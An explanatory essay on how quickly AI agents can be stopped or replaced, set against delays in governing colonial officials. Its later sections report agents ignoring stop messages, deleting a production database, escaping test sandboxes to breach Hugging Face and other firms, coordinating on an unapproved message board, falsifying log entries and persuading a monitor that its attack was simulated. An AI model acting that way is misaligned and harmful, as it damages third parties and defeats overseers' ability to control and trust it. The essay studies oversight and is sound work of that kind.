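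*Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (Malis, 2021) measures the effects of a change of personnel more directly, using data on American ambassadors from 1960 to 2014. Ambassadors normally move after about three years, so Malis used each ambassador's arrival date to predict the next change. This largely avoids counting cases in which Washington withdrew an ambassador because relations were already going wrong. A change of ambassador raised the chance of a militarised dispute with the host country that year by 2.2 percentage points and cut American exports there by about 10%.

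Militarised disputes arose in only about 1% of the years without a change, so the first effect is large. It is also uncertain, with a margin of error from almost zero to more than four percentage points. By a simpler calculation, exports fell by only 2.3%.

Malis blames lost influence more than lost knowledge. The diplomat who runs an embassy between ambassadors has full legal powers but tends to avoid controversial decisions and has less influence in Washington. A new ambassador also has to learn the job and build up goodwill. The figures don't separate these causes, because they combine the old ambassador's last months, the gap and the new one's first months. Barlow, who overturned a whole system of alliances while filling in, was much bolder than Malis's diplomats.

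People take some of their knowledge with them when they change posts. Barteska and Lee's *Bureaucrats and the Korean Export Miracle* (2024) studies the managers of South Korea's export promotion offices in 87 countries between 1965 and 2000, whom the agency moved every three years. Replacing an average manager with one who was one standard deviation better, or better than about five in six, raised exports by 37%, about as much as opening an office did.

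Experience made a smaller difference. When a manager took over an office elsewhere, exports of a product rose by 3.0% if demand for it had happened to grow during his first posting. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that choosing a capable person can matter more than choosing an experienced one. However, these managers brought knowledge of a trade with them. A governor who moved from New Zealand to the Cape could still use his administrative skill, but knowing whom to trust in Auckland no longer helped him.

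In some colonies, a new official changed very little. Cai (2015), in *Colonial Administrators and Public Educational Investments in French West Africa*, studied district administrators between 1906 and 1929. After accounting for lasting differences between districts, Cai found that the identity of the administrator explained less than 3% of the variation in education spending. The first administrators seem to have mattered most, and later ones tended to follow their lead. This is a master's thesis about officials well below the rank of governor, but Do, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *Emperors Without Scepters*, found something similar in the same region. The personalities of the first French district leaders affected how hostile people were to colonial rule, and that hostility led to more civil conflict in modern times.

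### What Wellesley's successors could undo

Cornwallis had come to India pledged to reverse Wellesley's policy, and within a day of Cornwallis's landing Wellesley learned that he meant to start at once. On 19 September, when he was already dying, Cornwallis set out his plan in a dispatch to Lake. The Company would return Gwalior and the district of Gohad to Sindhia and give Holkar back his family's lands. It would end its alliances west of the river Jumna, and it would let Sindhia have Delhi if it could move the Mughal emperor elsewhere. Lake objected that the Company would break its word if it abandoned princes it had promised to protect, unless they asked it to. Cornwallis died before Lake's letter reached him.

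Barlow carried out much of the plan. By January 1806 the Company had made peace with both Maratha rulers. Sindhia got Gwalior and Gohad. This was less of a reversal than it looked, because Wellesley had considered returning them, according to a speech in Hansard's *India Budget*. Barlow then added articles to both treaties that withdrew British protection from the states west of the Jumna. He also gave Holkar the district of Rampura, which Malcolm had refused to surrender in the negotiations.

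Barlow could do all this quickly because it only required the Company to give something up. Taking it back would have been much harder. On his way home, Holkar stopped at Jaipur for a month and extorted 1.8 million rupees from the raja. He then attacked the raja of Bundi, who had once sheltered a retreating British force.

*Administration of Lord Cornwallis and Sir George Barlow, 1805–7* blames the withdrawal for twelve years of disorder, which ended only after the Company assembled more than 100,000 men in 1817. Its author was sure that Wellesley would have brought peace to India if he had stayed five months longer. Nobody can test that, and Wellesley's own wars had helped fill northern India with unemployed soldiers looking for plunder.

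Barlow kept the alliances that he thought British power depended on. The ruler of Hyderabad wanted to break with the Company and had begun negotiating with Holkar and Sindhia. Barlow made him reinstate a minister who favoured the British and accept closer supervision. The directors also wanted to loosen the treaty of Bassein, which Wellesley had made with the Peshwa, the nominal head of the Marathas. Barlow refused every proposal to change it because he thought leaving it would only encourage the Marathas to attack British interests. This is probably the best argument for having had an experienced man in charge, since he was willing to tell the directors that one of their instructions would do damage. He had, however, ignored a similar warning from Lake about Jaipur.

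Wellesley's debts limited what his successors could do, whatever they thought of his policy. The Company owed about 310 million rupees when he left, up from 170 million the year before he arrived, although the Victorian history also gives a smaller figure for the increase. Its yearly revenue had nearly doubled too, largely because of the land he had taken, so giving up all his conquests would have made the debt harder to service.

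Lake's army had gone five months without pay. The Company was also spending 600,000 rupees a month on irregular troops it had lured away from Indian princes and no longer needed. Cornwallis said he would rather fight these men than pay them, but he could not discharge them without paying what he owed them. To raise the money, he took 2.5 million rupees that the Company's China ships at Madras were carrying to buy goods. Barlow turned the yearly deficit into a surplus within two years, once the war was over and he had cut military spending.

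## How quickly can an AI agent be paused, throttled or replaced in practice?

An operator can usually end an agent's main program in a second or two, but stopping everything the agent has set in motion can take much longer. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced that agents in its cybersecurity tests had been acting against real people and organisations. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. The institute was running the agents itself, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to act. Even so, an hour is about a thousandth of the time a letter took to reach Calcutta in 1844.

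Pausing an agent can be as quick as shutting it down, because the software only has to hold back the next step of the agent's loop. Throttling it may take no longer than changing a setting. Replacing it is quick if another model is ready to take over, but finding out whether that model does the job well takes longer.

### What a stop has to reach

A complete stop can have five parts. The operator ends the running program, cancels any actions the agent has already sent, stops any sub-agents it has started, then revokes its credentials and prevents it from restarting.

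The documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents on a user's own computer, covers most of these steps in detail. Users instruct the agents through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and a background program called the Gateway runs the agents. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* and *Manage the Gateway service*, how much stops depends on how the user requests it.

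| What the user does | What it stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Quits the Mac app | The app itself | The Gateway and all its agents |
| Sends `/stop` in the chat | The agent's current work, its queue and its sub-agents | Commands that the agent deliberately set to run in the background |
| Uses the ordinary abort function without naming a task | The agent's current work | Its sub-agents |
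| Stops the Gateway | Every agent the Gateway runs | Nothing at first, but the Gateway can start again at the next login or reboot |

Even a successful stop may not take effect immediately. When a user asks an agent in a chat to stop the Gateway, the first reply confirms only that the software has scheduled the stop. The Gateway then gives running work a grace period to finish and cancels whatever is left. This reduces the risk of half-written files but gives a misbehaving agent a little more time to act.

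Ending the process does not cancel requests that have already reached another computer. If the shop's agent has told a payment company to refund £40, the refund goes ahead unless someone cancels it there. A badly timed stop can also leave the operator unsure whether the refund went through, because the program may end after sending the request but before recording the reply. Someone then has to check before trying again, or the customer may get two refunds.

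Sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them finishes its work or runs out of time, as they do in OpenClaw. This is useful when the parent has handed over a long job, but operators cannot assume the work has stopped just because the parent is inactive. By default, an OpenClaw agent can have five active sub-agents, and each of those can start its own, down to five levels, so a single request could in principle start hundreds of them. Similarly, ending a program in an operating system often does not end the other programs it has started.

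A throttle can miss sub-agents too. OpenClaw limits how many sub-agents can work at once, but the limit applies to each parent agent, not to the whole computer. If a stop reaches only some of them, OpenClaw reports how many it stopped and how many it didn't, and the user has to find the rest and try again.

Cloudflare, a company that runs other firms' software on its servers, offers a command that immediately stops a sub-agent and any sub-agents below it. According to Cloudflare's *Sub agents*, the stopped sub-agent keeps its stored data and starts again the next time its parent calls it. The command is therefore more like a pause than a removal, and an operator who wants the work to end also has to keep the parent from calling the sub-agent again.

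Revoking an agent's credentials limits what it can do even if part of it is still running. Okta, which manages logins for companies, has a kill switch for AI agents. An administrator must operate it by hand, disabling the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises its access. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, the temporary passes that let it into other systems. Tokens it already has keep working until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too. An agent that obtained a one-hour token just before the kill switch was used could therefore keep using it for most of that hour.

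Staff have to operate Okta's switch by hand because suspicious behaviour does not trigger it, though Okta plans to add automatic triggers. For now, it tells companies that need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. The speed of the response depends on whether someone is on duty, sees the alert and knows which three things to disable.

Restarts, by contrast, are often automatic. Operating systems commonly restart background programs that crash, and a program that its owner killed in a hurry can look like one that crashed. After the OpenClaw Gateway restarts, interrupted sub-agents can resume from their saved conversations if the software can confirm that the person who started them still has the authority to do so. This can happen even after a hard kill, which ends a program without giving it time to clean up. Killing the program can therefore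 be less final than using an explicit stop command, since sub-agents that the user stopped with that command do not resume.

Users can prevent this if they know how. On a Mac, adding an option to the stop command keeps the Gateway off after a reboot. On Linux, the user has to block the service separately. Changing a shared password also helps, because work started under the old password cannot resume automatically.

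### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, could not stop an OpenClaw agent that was clearing out her email. After using it for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, she had asked it to check her real inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about what happened next.

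The real inbox was much bigger. When a long session fills a model's context, the software shortens the earlier part so that the agent can continue, which is called compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the deletions to compaction, as did Yue, who said the agent had lost her original instruction that way. The order to wait was apparently no longer in the text the model was working from.

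At 6:00 in the evening, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to delete old mail. Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and killed all the processes. By the agent's own account, it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt an agent automatically. The release notes do not mention Yue, but both phrases match her messages. If the software did not recognise them before, it would have passed them to the model as ordinary text, and nothing would have forced the agent to stop. The new version still required the whole message to match a stop phrase, so "Stop don't do anything" might have failed again.

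A stop message that only the model reads can be as ineffective as the directors' order about Coote's allowances. But a stop phrase that the software recognises halts the loop whatever the model would have output next. Yue's messages probably reached her computer within seconds, so the delivery delay came from how the software handled them rather than from distance.

When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction, which put it back into the model's context.

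The agent also reported that it had written a rule into its memory file to show the plan and get approval before acting. A rule in a file is less likely to be lost in compaction than an instruction in a conversation, but it does not block any action. In current versions of OpenClaw, sub-agents do not receive the memory file. She called the episode a "rookie mistake". Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions.

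### How long replacement takes

Software can redirect an agent's requests to another model in seconds, sometimes without human approval. OpenClaw users can list fallback models, which the software tries in turn when the first choice is unavailable. It takes much longer to find out whether the new model does the work properly. A model that answers a shop's customers politely may still apply the refund rules differently from the old one, and the shop can learn this only by testing the model on old cases or checking its decisions on new ones.

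Going back to a version that people have already used avoids much of this testing. OpenAI did so in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI published the dates the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem but did not remove it. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults, and was completed on Tuesday 29 April.

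The operator took about three days from the start of the release to decide that something was wrong, and about one more day to complete the rollback. An instant rollback would therefore have spared users only about a day of the flattering model. The change to the instructions shows that an operator can sometimes make a partial repair within hours while it prepares a full replacement.

Testing a replacement takes time and can still miss an important fault. The flattering update was itself a replacement, and it had done well in OpenAI's tests. A small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests used to approve a release specifically measured flattery.

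Restoring the old model was easier than replacing an agent in the middle of tasks. ChatGPT was mostly answering questions, so OpenAI did not have to find half-finished payments or give the old version a record of commitments made by the new one. OpenAI also still had the old version available, whereas the ministers who reinstated Grey had to wait for him to sail back to the Cape.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

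The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop or replace their own systems, and would let the government order them to do it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

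The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The secretary of homeland security would have to update these definitions every year.

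Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Throttling appears only in a separate list of graduated measures that the secretary must consider requiring. The list also includes moving services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), goes further than the bill by describing the ability to throttle as a firm requirement.

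The secretary could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. In the sponsors' announcement, one supporter points out that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to avoid being shut down.

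The company, rather than officials, would carry out the order, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules and $2 million a day for other violations.

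The government would probably be slow to order a stop. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and officials would then have to consult one another and decide what had happened. The bill sets no deadline for either the decision or the stop. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

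This objection is stronger against the emergency orders than against the rest of the bill. A company with working controls could use them long before an official told it to, so the duty to maintain controls could matter more for speed than the orders do. Thierer also worries that companies would treat the government's requirements as enough and stop competing to be safer. Whether they would depends on how demanding the rules are and how much the companies would have done without them.

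The sponsors also want to give the government clearer legal authority. They complain that the Department of Commerce had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

It is unclear whether the bill would apply to the OpenAI incident, though its sponsors present it partly as a response. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the company must offer the system to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A regulator might reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left theirs, but it would still be unclear whether the bill covers an unreleased model.

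On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

### Weights that other people have downloaded

A developer can directly stop a model only on computers that the developer controls. If an agent relies on a model that the developer hosts, the developer can refuse the agent's requests, so that the model no longer generates the agent's next steps. The developer can do this even when the agent's operator is asleep or cannot be found. Refusing requests may not stop the agent, however, because it could switch to a fallback model if it has one.

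Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A person with a copy can run the model on their own computer without any connection to the developer. If the developer later finds a serious fault, it can shut down its own service, remove the download and warn users, but it cannot switch off the copies.

Each person who runs a copy can still stop it as quickly as any other program, and a cloud company can cut off a customer who runs one on its machines. But no single organisation can stop every copy at once. The developer may not know who has them, so stopping the model everywhere would mean finding all its operators and persuading or forcing each one to shut it down.

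The AI Kill Switch Act does little about downloaded copies of a model. It directs the secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how developers make weights available, but it does not explain what a company must do about copies that others hold. Someone who runs a downloaded model privately would fall outside the definition of a covered company, as would a business that earns less than $500 million from it. A large company that publishes weights might still be covered because of the service it hosts. If regulators applied its duty to be able to "shut down such technology" only to that service, the company could comply while downloaded copies kept running. It could not comply if the duty included those copies.

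## What if the harm is done before anyone notices?

Stopping an agent can prevent only the harm it would have done after someone noticed. If its harmful work lasts ten hours and someone notices after three, an instant stop prevents the last seven hours of it. If someone notices after the ten hours are over, an instant stop prevents none of it.

An agent can do serious damage in a single act, too quickly for anyone to react. Damage can also build up over hours or days while nobody able to stop the agent is watching. Both happened under colonial governors. Frere's ultimatum to the Zulus was a single act, and discontent with Lord Dalhousie built up unnoticed in Lower Canada.

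Closer monitoring can catch damage that builds up over time, but it does little against a single quick act. Someone has to prevent that act or make it reversible.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In late April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. A single request removed the database and all the volume's backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

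Nobody could realistically have stopped the deletion in time. A person watching the screen would have had to read the request, see what it would do and intervene before the agent sent it. Once Railway had the request, killing the agent would not have cancelled it. The decision and delivery delays made no difference because the deletion was finished before anyone could start deciding.

Reports disagree about what PocketOS lost. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* said the agent wiped out months of data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a 27 April entry in its database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". But according to Tom's Hardware, Railway restored the data later that week, apparently in full, after first indicating that it could not. MIT Sloan Management Review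 Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* also says the data was recovered. The later accounts are more likely to be right, because Crane wrote his post only a day after the deletion, before Railway had recovered anything.

The lasting harm was therefore the disruption, which most reports put at about thirty hours. That may be too low, because the timeline in Crane's post covered thirty hours and the data was still missing when he wrote it. Some of his customers could not run their businesses without the software.

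Railway then applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely. An agent can still make the same mistake in nine seconds, but a customer covered by the delay has two days to notice and reverse it. Another safeguard against irreversible acts is to require approval in advance, as Parliament did in 1784 for most wars in India.

Written safety rules did not protect PocketOS, because none of them blocked the request. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken.

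### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The test environment should have kept them off the open internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's August technical report gives the following dates.

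| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
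| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC leads OpenAI to start stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
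| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and blocks new runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the research model's family has shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, and shut it down |

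The agents first extracted information from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came a little over eight days later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the gap at a week, which fits if she counts from the end of the breach to 20 July. Either way, the breach ended before OpenAI knew about it, so stopping the agents instantly on 19 July would not have protected Hugging Face.

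The breach also ended without an order from OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. Traffic on the message board fell sharply late the next day. Hugging Face was also working to expel the intruder.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI was slow to find out or slow to decide. One of its teams saw unapproved internet access in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. About forty days had passed since the sighting, as long as mail took to get from London to Calcutta in 1844, even though everyone involved worked for the same company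 and could have sent a message in seconds.

By 27 June, people with a say in whether to stop the run had traced the alert to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network. Most of the delay after that was in deciding whether to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the alert as one of several warnings that the company failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The staff's mistake is understandable, because signs of hacking are easy to dismiss during a hacking test.

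A stop on 27 June would have come two weeks before the breach, but it might not have prevented it. Staff took the service offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt version running within about five and a half hours of opening the incident. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 12:06 a.m. on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI had stopped the activity without understanding all of it, so the pause delayed the trouble by only a few days. A stop in June would probably have prevented the breach only if it had prompted someone to find out what the team in May already knew.

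### How much the agents did in the meantime

Hugging Face's timeline of the attack counts about 17,600 actions by the agents between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). That is an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The count includes preparations on other companies' systems before the agents got into Hugging Face.

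noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, when the agents got in. At the average rate that day, each hour's delay in stopping them allowed about 320 more actions.

Hugging Face said that most of these actions failed and "went nowhere", according to Fortune (2026), but together they gradually opened a way in. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of harm. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests they were taking.

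Stopping a single agent would have done little. Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

On 19 July a faster decision would probably have prevented harm, this time to OpenAI. The alert concerned agents attacking the company's own systems, some of them using access material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders took five hours and 34 minutes to start stopping the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. They had read all the secrets within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert, so stopping them in the first hour or two might have prevented that.

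Stopping the agents also took longer than sending a single command. OpenAI began stopping the active runs on the evening of 19 July and dates its first containment measures to 20 July, when it blocked new runs. It reached the last known checkpoint ten days after the first stop. That checkpoint had little traffic, and OpenAI reports no harm from it, but staff had to find it before they could shut it down.

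### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began looking on Thursday 23 July, found signs that agents might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on Monday 27 July, though it could reach only two of them at first.

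The three incidents involved six runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet by mistake.

In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in that transcript, it carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

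The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic learned of it twelve to sixteen weeks later. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. Anthropic decided to stop the evaluations in less than a day, on weaker evidence than OpenAI's staff had on 27 June. But the runs had ended long before, so stopping could only prevent new incidents.

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January. The AI agents Anthropic used for its July search had missed a set of transcripts that included the one from this incident. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident had gone undetected for six to eight months, about as long as an order took to reach Calcutta in Hastings's day.

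Each run in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so anyone checking the logs during the tests would have had plenty of time to intervene. Even someone who checked every three hours could have stopped a run with most of it still to go.

The malicious package left much less time. It was online for about an hour before PyPI's own security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Checking every three hours could easily have missed the whole episode.

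### Where the time went

| Case | Detection | Decision | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | After the deletion, which took nine seconds | Too late to matter | Too late to matter |
| OpenAI's early warnings | About a month, from late May to the alert of 27 June | Eight days, until staff acted on 5 July | Same day |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Just over eight days, from 11 to 19 July | About five and a half hours | Hours to block new runs, ten days to reach the last checkpoint |
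| Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to sixteen weeks | Less than a day | Same day, but the runs had already ended |
| Anthropic's January incident | Six to eight months | Too late to matter | Too late to matter |

The second row depends on who counts as having the power to act. If the team that saw the activity in late May could have stopped it, then OpenAI detected the problem almost at once and took about forty days to decide.

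The eight days at Hugging Face made up about 97% of the time between the agents' first success there and OpenAI's first move to stop the runs. In Hastings's case, delivery took about 94% of the time between the offer to resign and when the letter was read in Calcutta. At OpenAI, a faster stop command would have saved hours at most, while earlier detection could have saved more than a week.

How quickly an operator contains an incident after discovering it is a poor measure of how much harm was done. The UK's AI Security Institute contained its own incident within roughly an hour, counted from discovery. If an agent has been active for three months before anyone notices, containing it in a minute instead of an hour makes almost no difference to the total harm.

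### When logs helped and when nobody read them

One reply is that AI agents leave a kind of record that governors never did. Hastings could hold back a letter or ignore a question, but the software around an agent can record every action it takes, often with the model's written reasoning. The operator can read that record immediately or search it years later.

Hugging Face's response supports this. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models already sorting through its security data picked out the pattern that revealed the intrusion. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The agents had got in on a Saturday, so detection probably took about two days. OpenAI took more than eight days, although the agents were its own. Hugging Face then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task it said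 would usually have taken days. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Logs also helped OpenAI and Hugging Face realise that they were investigating the same incident. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its own investigation.

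Anthropic could search its records for incidents that nobody had reported. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The Colonial Office could never have checked every act of every governor. The search can't prove that there were no other incidents, but it is much better evidence of that than a lack of complaints.

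However, all four of Anthropic's incidents were in its logs from the start. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling usually catches common problems but often misses rare ones. If the reviews had covered a random 10% of runs, they would have had a 10% chance of including an incident confined to one run, and about a 34% chance of including at least one of the four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried out its attack. The reviewer would also have had to recognise the incident in the transcript.

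Reading everything is expensive. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from the OpenAI incident. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI computing, but they still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. At Hugging Face, the problem was that the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards did not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. It had to switch to a model with downloadable weights that it could run itself.

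An agent can also mislead whoever reads its log. Anthropic tested newer monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's persistent arguments that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor, but they would have caught the other two incidents from the first search. In Anthropic's tests, separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

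Some of OpenAI's agents tried to disguise what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained entries an agent had successfully falsified, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors read. If so, an operator is in a much stronger position than the East India Company's directors were, but only if it keeps a copy of the log that the agent cannot alter.

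OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring works, since OpenAI improved it after studying what these agents had done, and the next incident may look different. But it suggests that the warning signs were already in the agents' recorded reasoning and actions.

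OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to alerts. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. Under this rule, staff would have needed a good reason to let the 27 June run continue, which they did because they saw no need to stop it.

If the system works as planned, staff should pause a suspicious run about an hour after a monitor flags it. That is short compared with the 10 to 34 hours that Anthropic's runs lasted, but it would have been far too long for PocketOS.

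## How much do rate limits and automatic halts help?

Rate limits and automatic halts can work well against harm that builds up over many actions. They do little against a single disastrous action unless it has to wait for a set time or for someone's approval. They also have to be able to block the agent's actions. In 2012 an American trading firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The account where the trouble appeared had a $2 million limit, but the limit didn't block the trades.

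### Acts per hour and hours of delay

The number of things an agent does before someone stops it depends on how fast it acts and on the three delays:

acts outside supervision = acts per hour × (detection delay + decision delay + delivery delay)

Throttling reduces how many actions an agent can take per hour. A faster stop command shortens only the time the command takes to reach the agent. An automatic halt can also shorten the time spent detecting trouble and deciding to stop, because software checks for the trouble and applies the rule.

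Suppose, for illustration, that Hastings gave ten orders a day. He would have given 2,370 in the 237 days before the council in Calcutta read the directors' letter. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions in about 108 hours, or 163 an hour, so they would have passed his total in under 15 hours. A combined cap of 10 actions an hour would have limited them to about 1,080 in the same 108 hours.

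The formula also helps an operator decide what to improve. Suppose agents take 163 actions an hour, someone notices the problem after eight days, deciding to stop them takes another five and a half hours, and stopping them takes one more hour. They take about 32,400 actions in that time.

| Change | Actions prevented |
|---|---|
| Make the stop instant | About 160 |
| Make the decision instant | About 900 |
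| Halve the agents' rate | About 16,200 |
| Notice after one day instead of eight | About 27,400 |

A throttle can also give people time to notice an attack before it succeeds. At 10 actions an hour, the agents would have needed 73 days to take 17,600 actions, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion after about two days. But a slower attack may take longer to notice. The agents took 7,677 actions on the day they got in, and the 240 a day allowed by the cap would have been much easier to overlook. If a cap halves the rate but doubles the detection delay, the agents do nearly as much as before.

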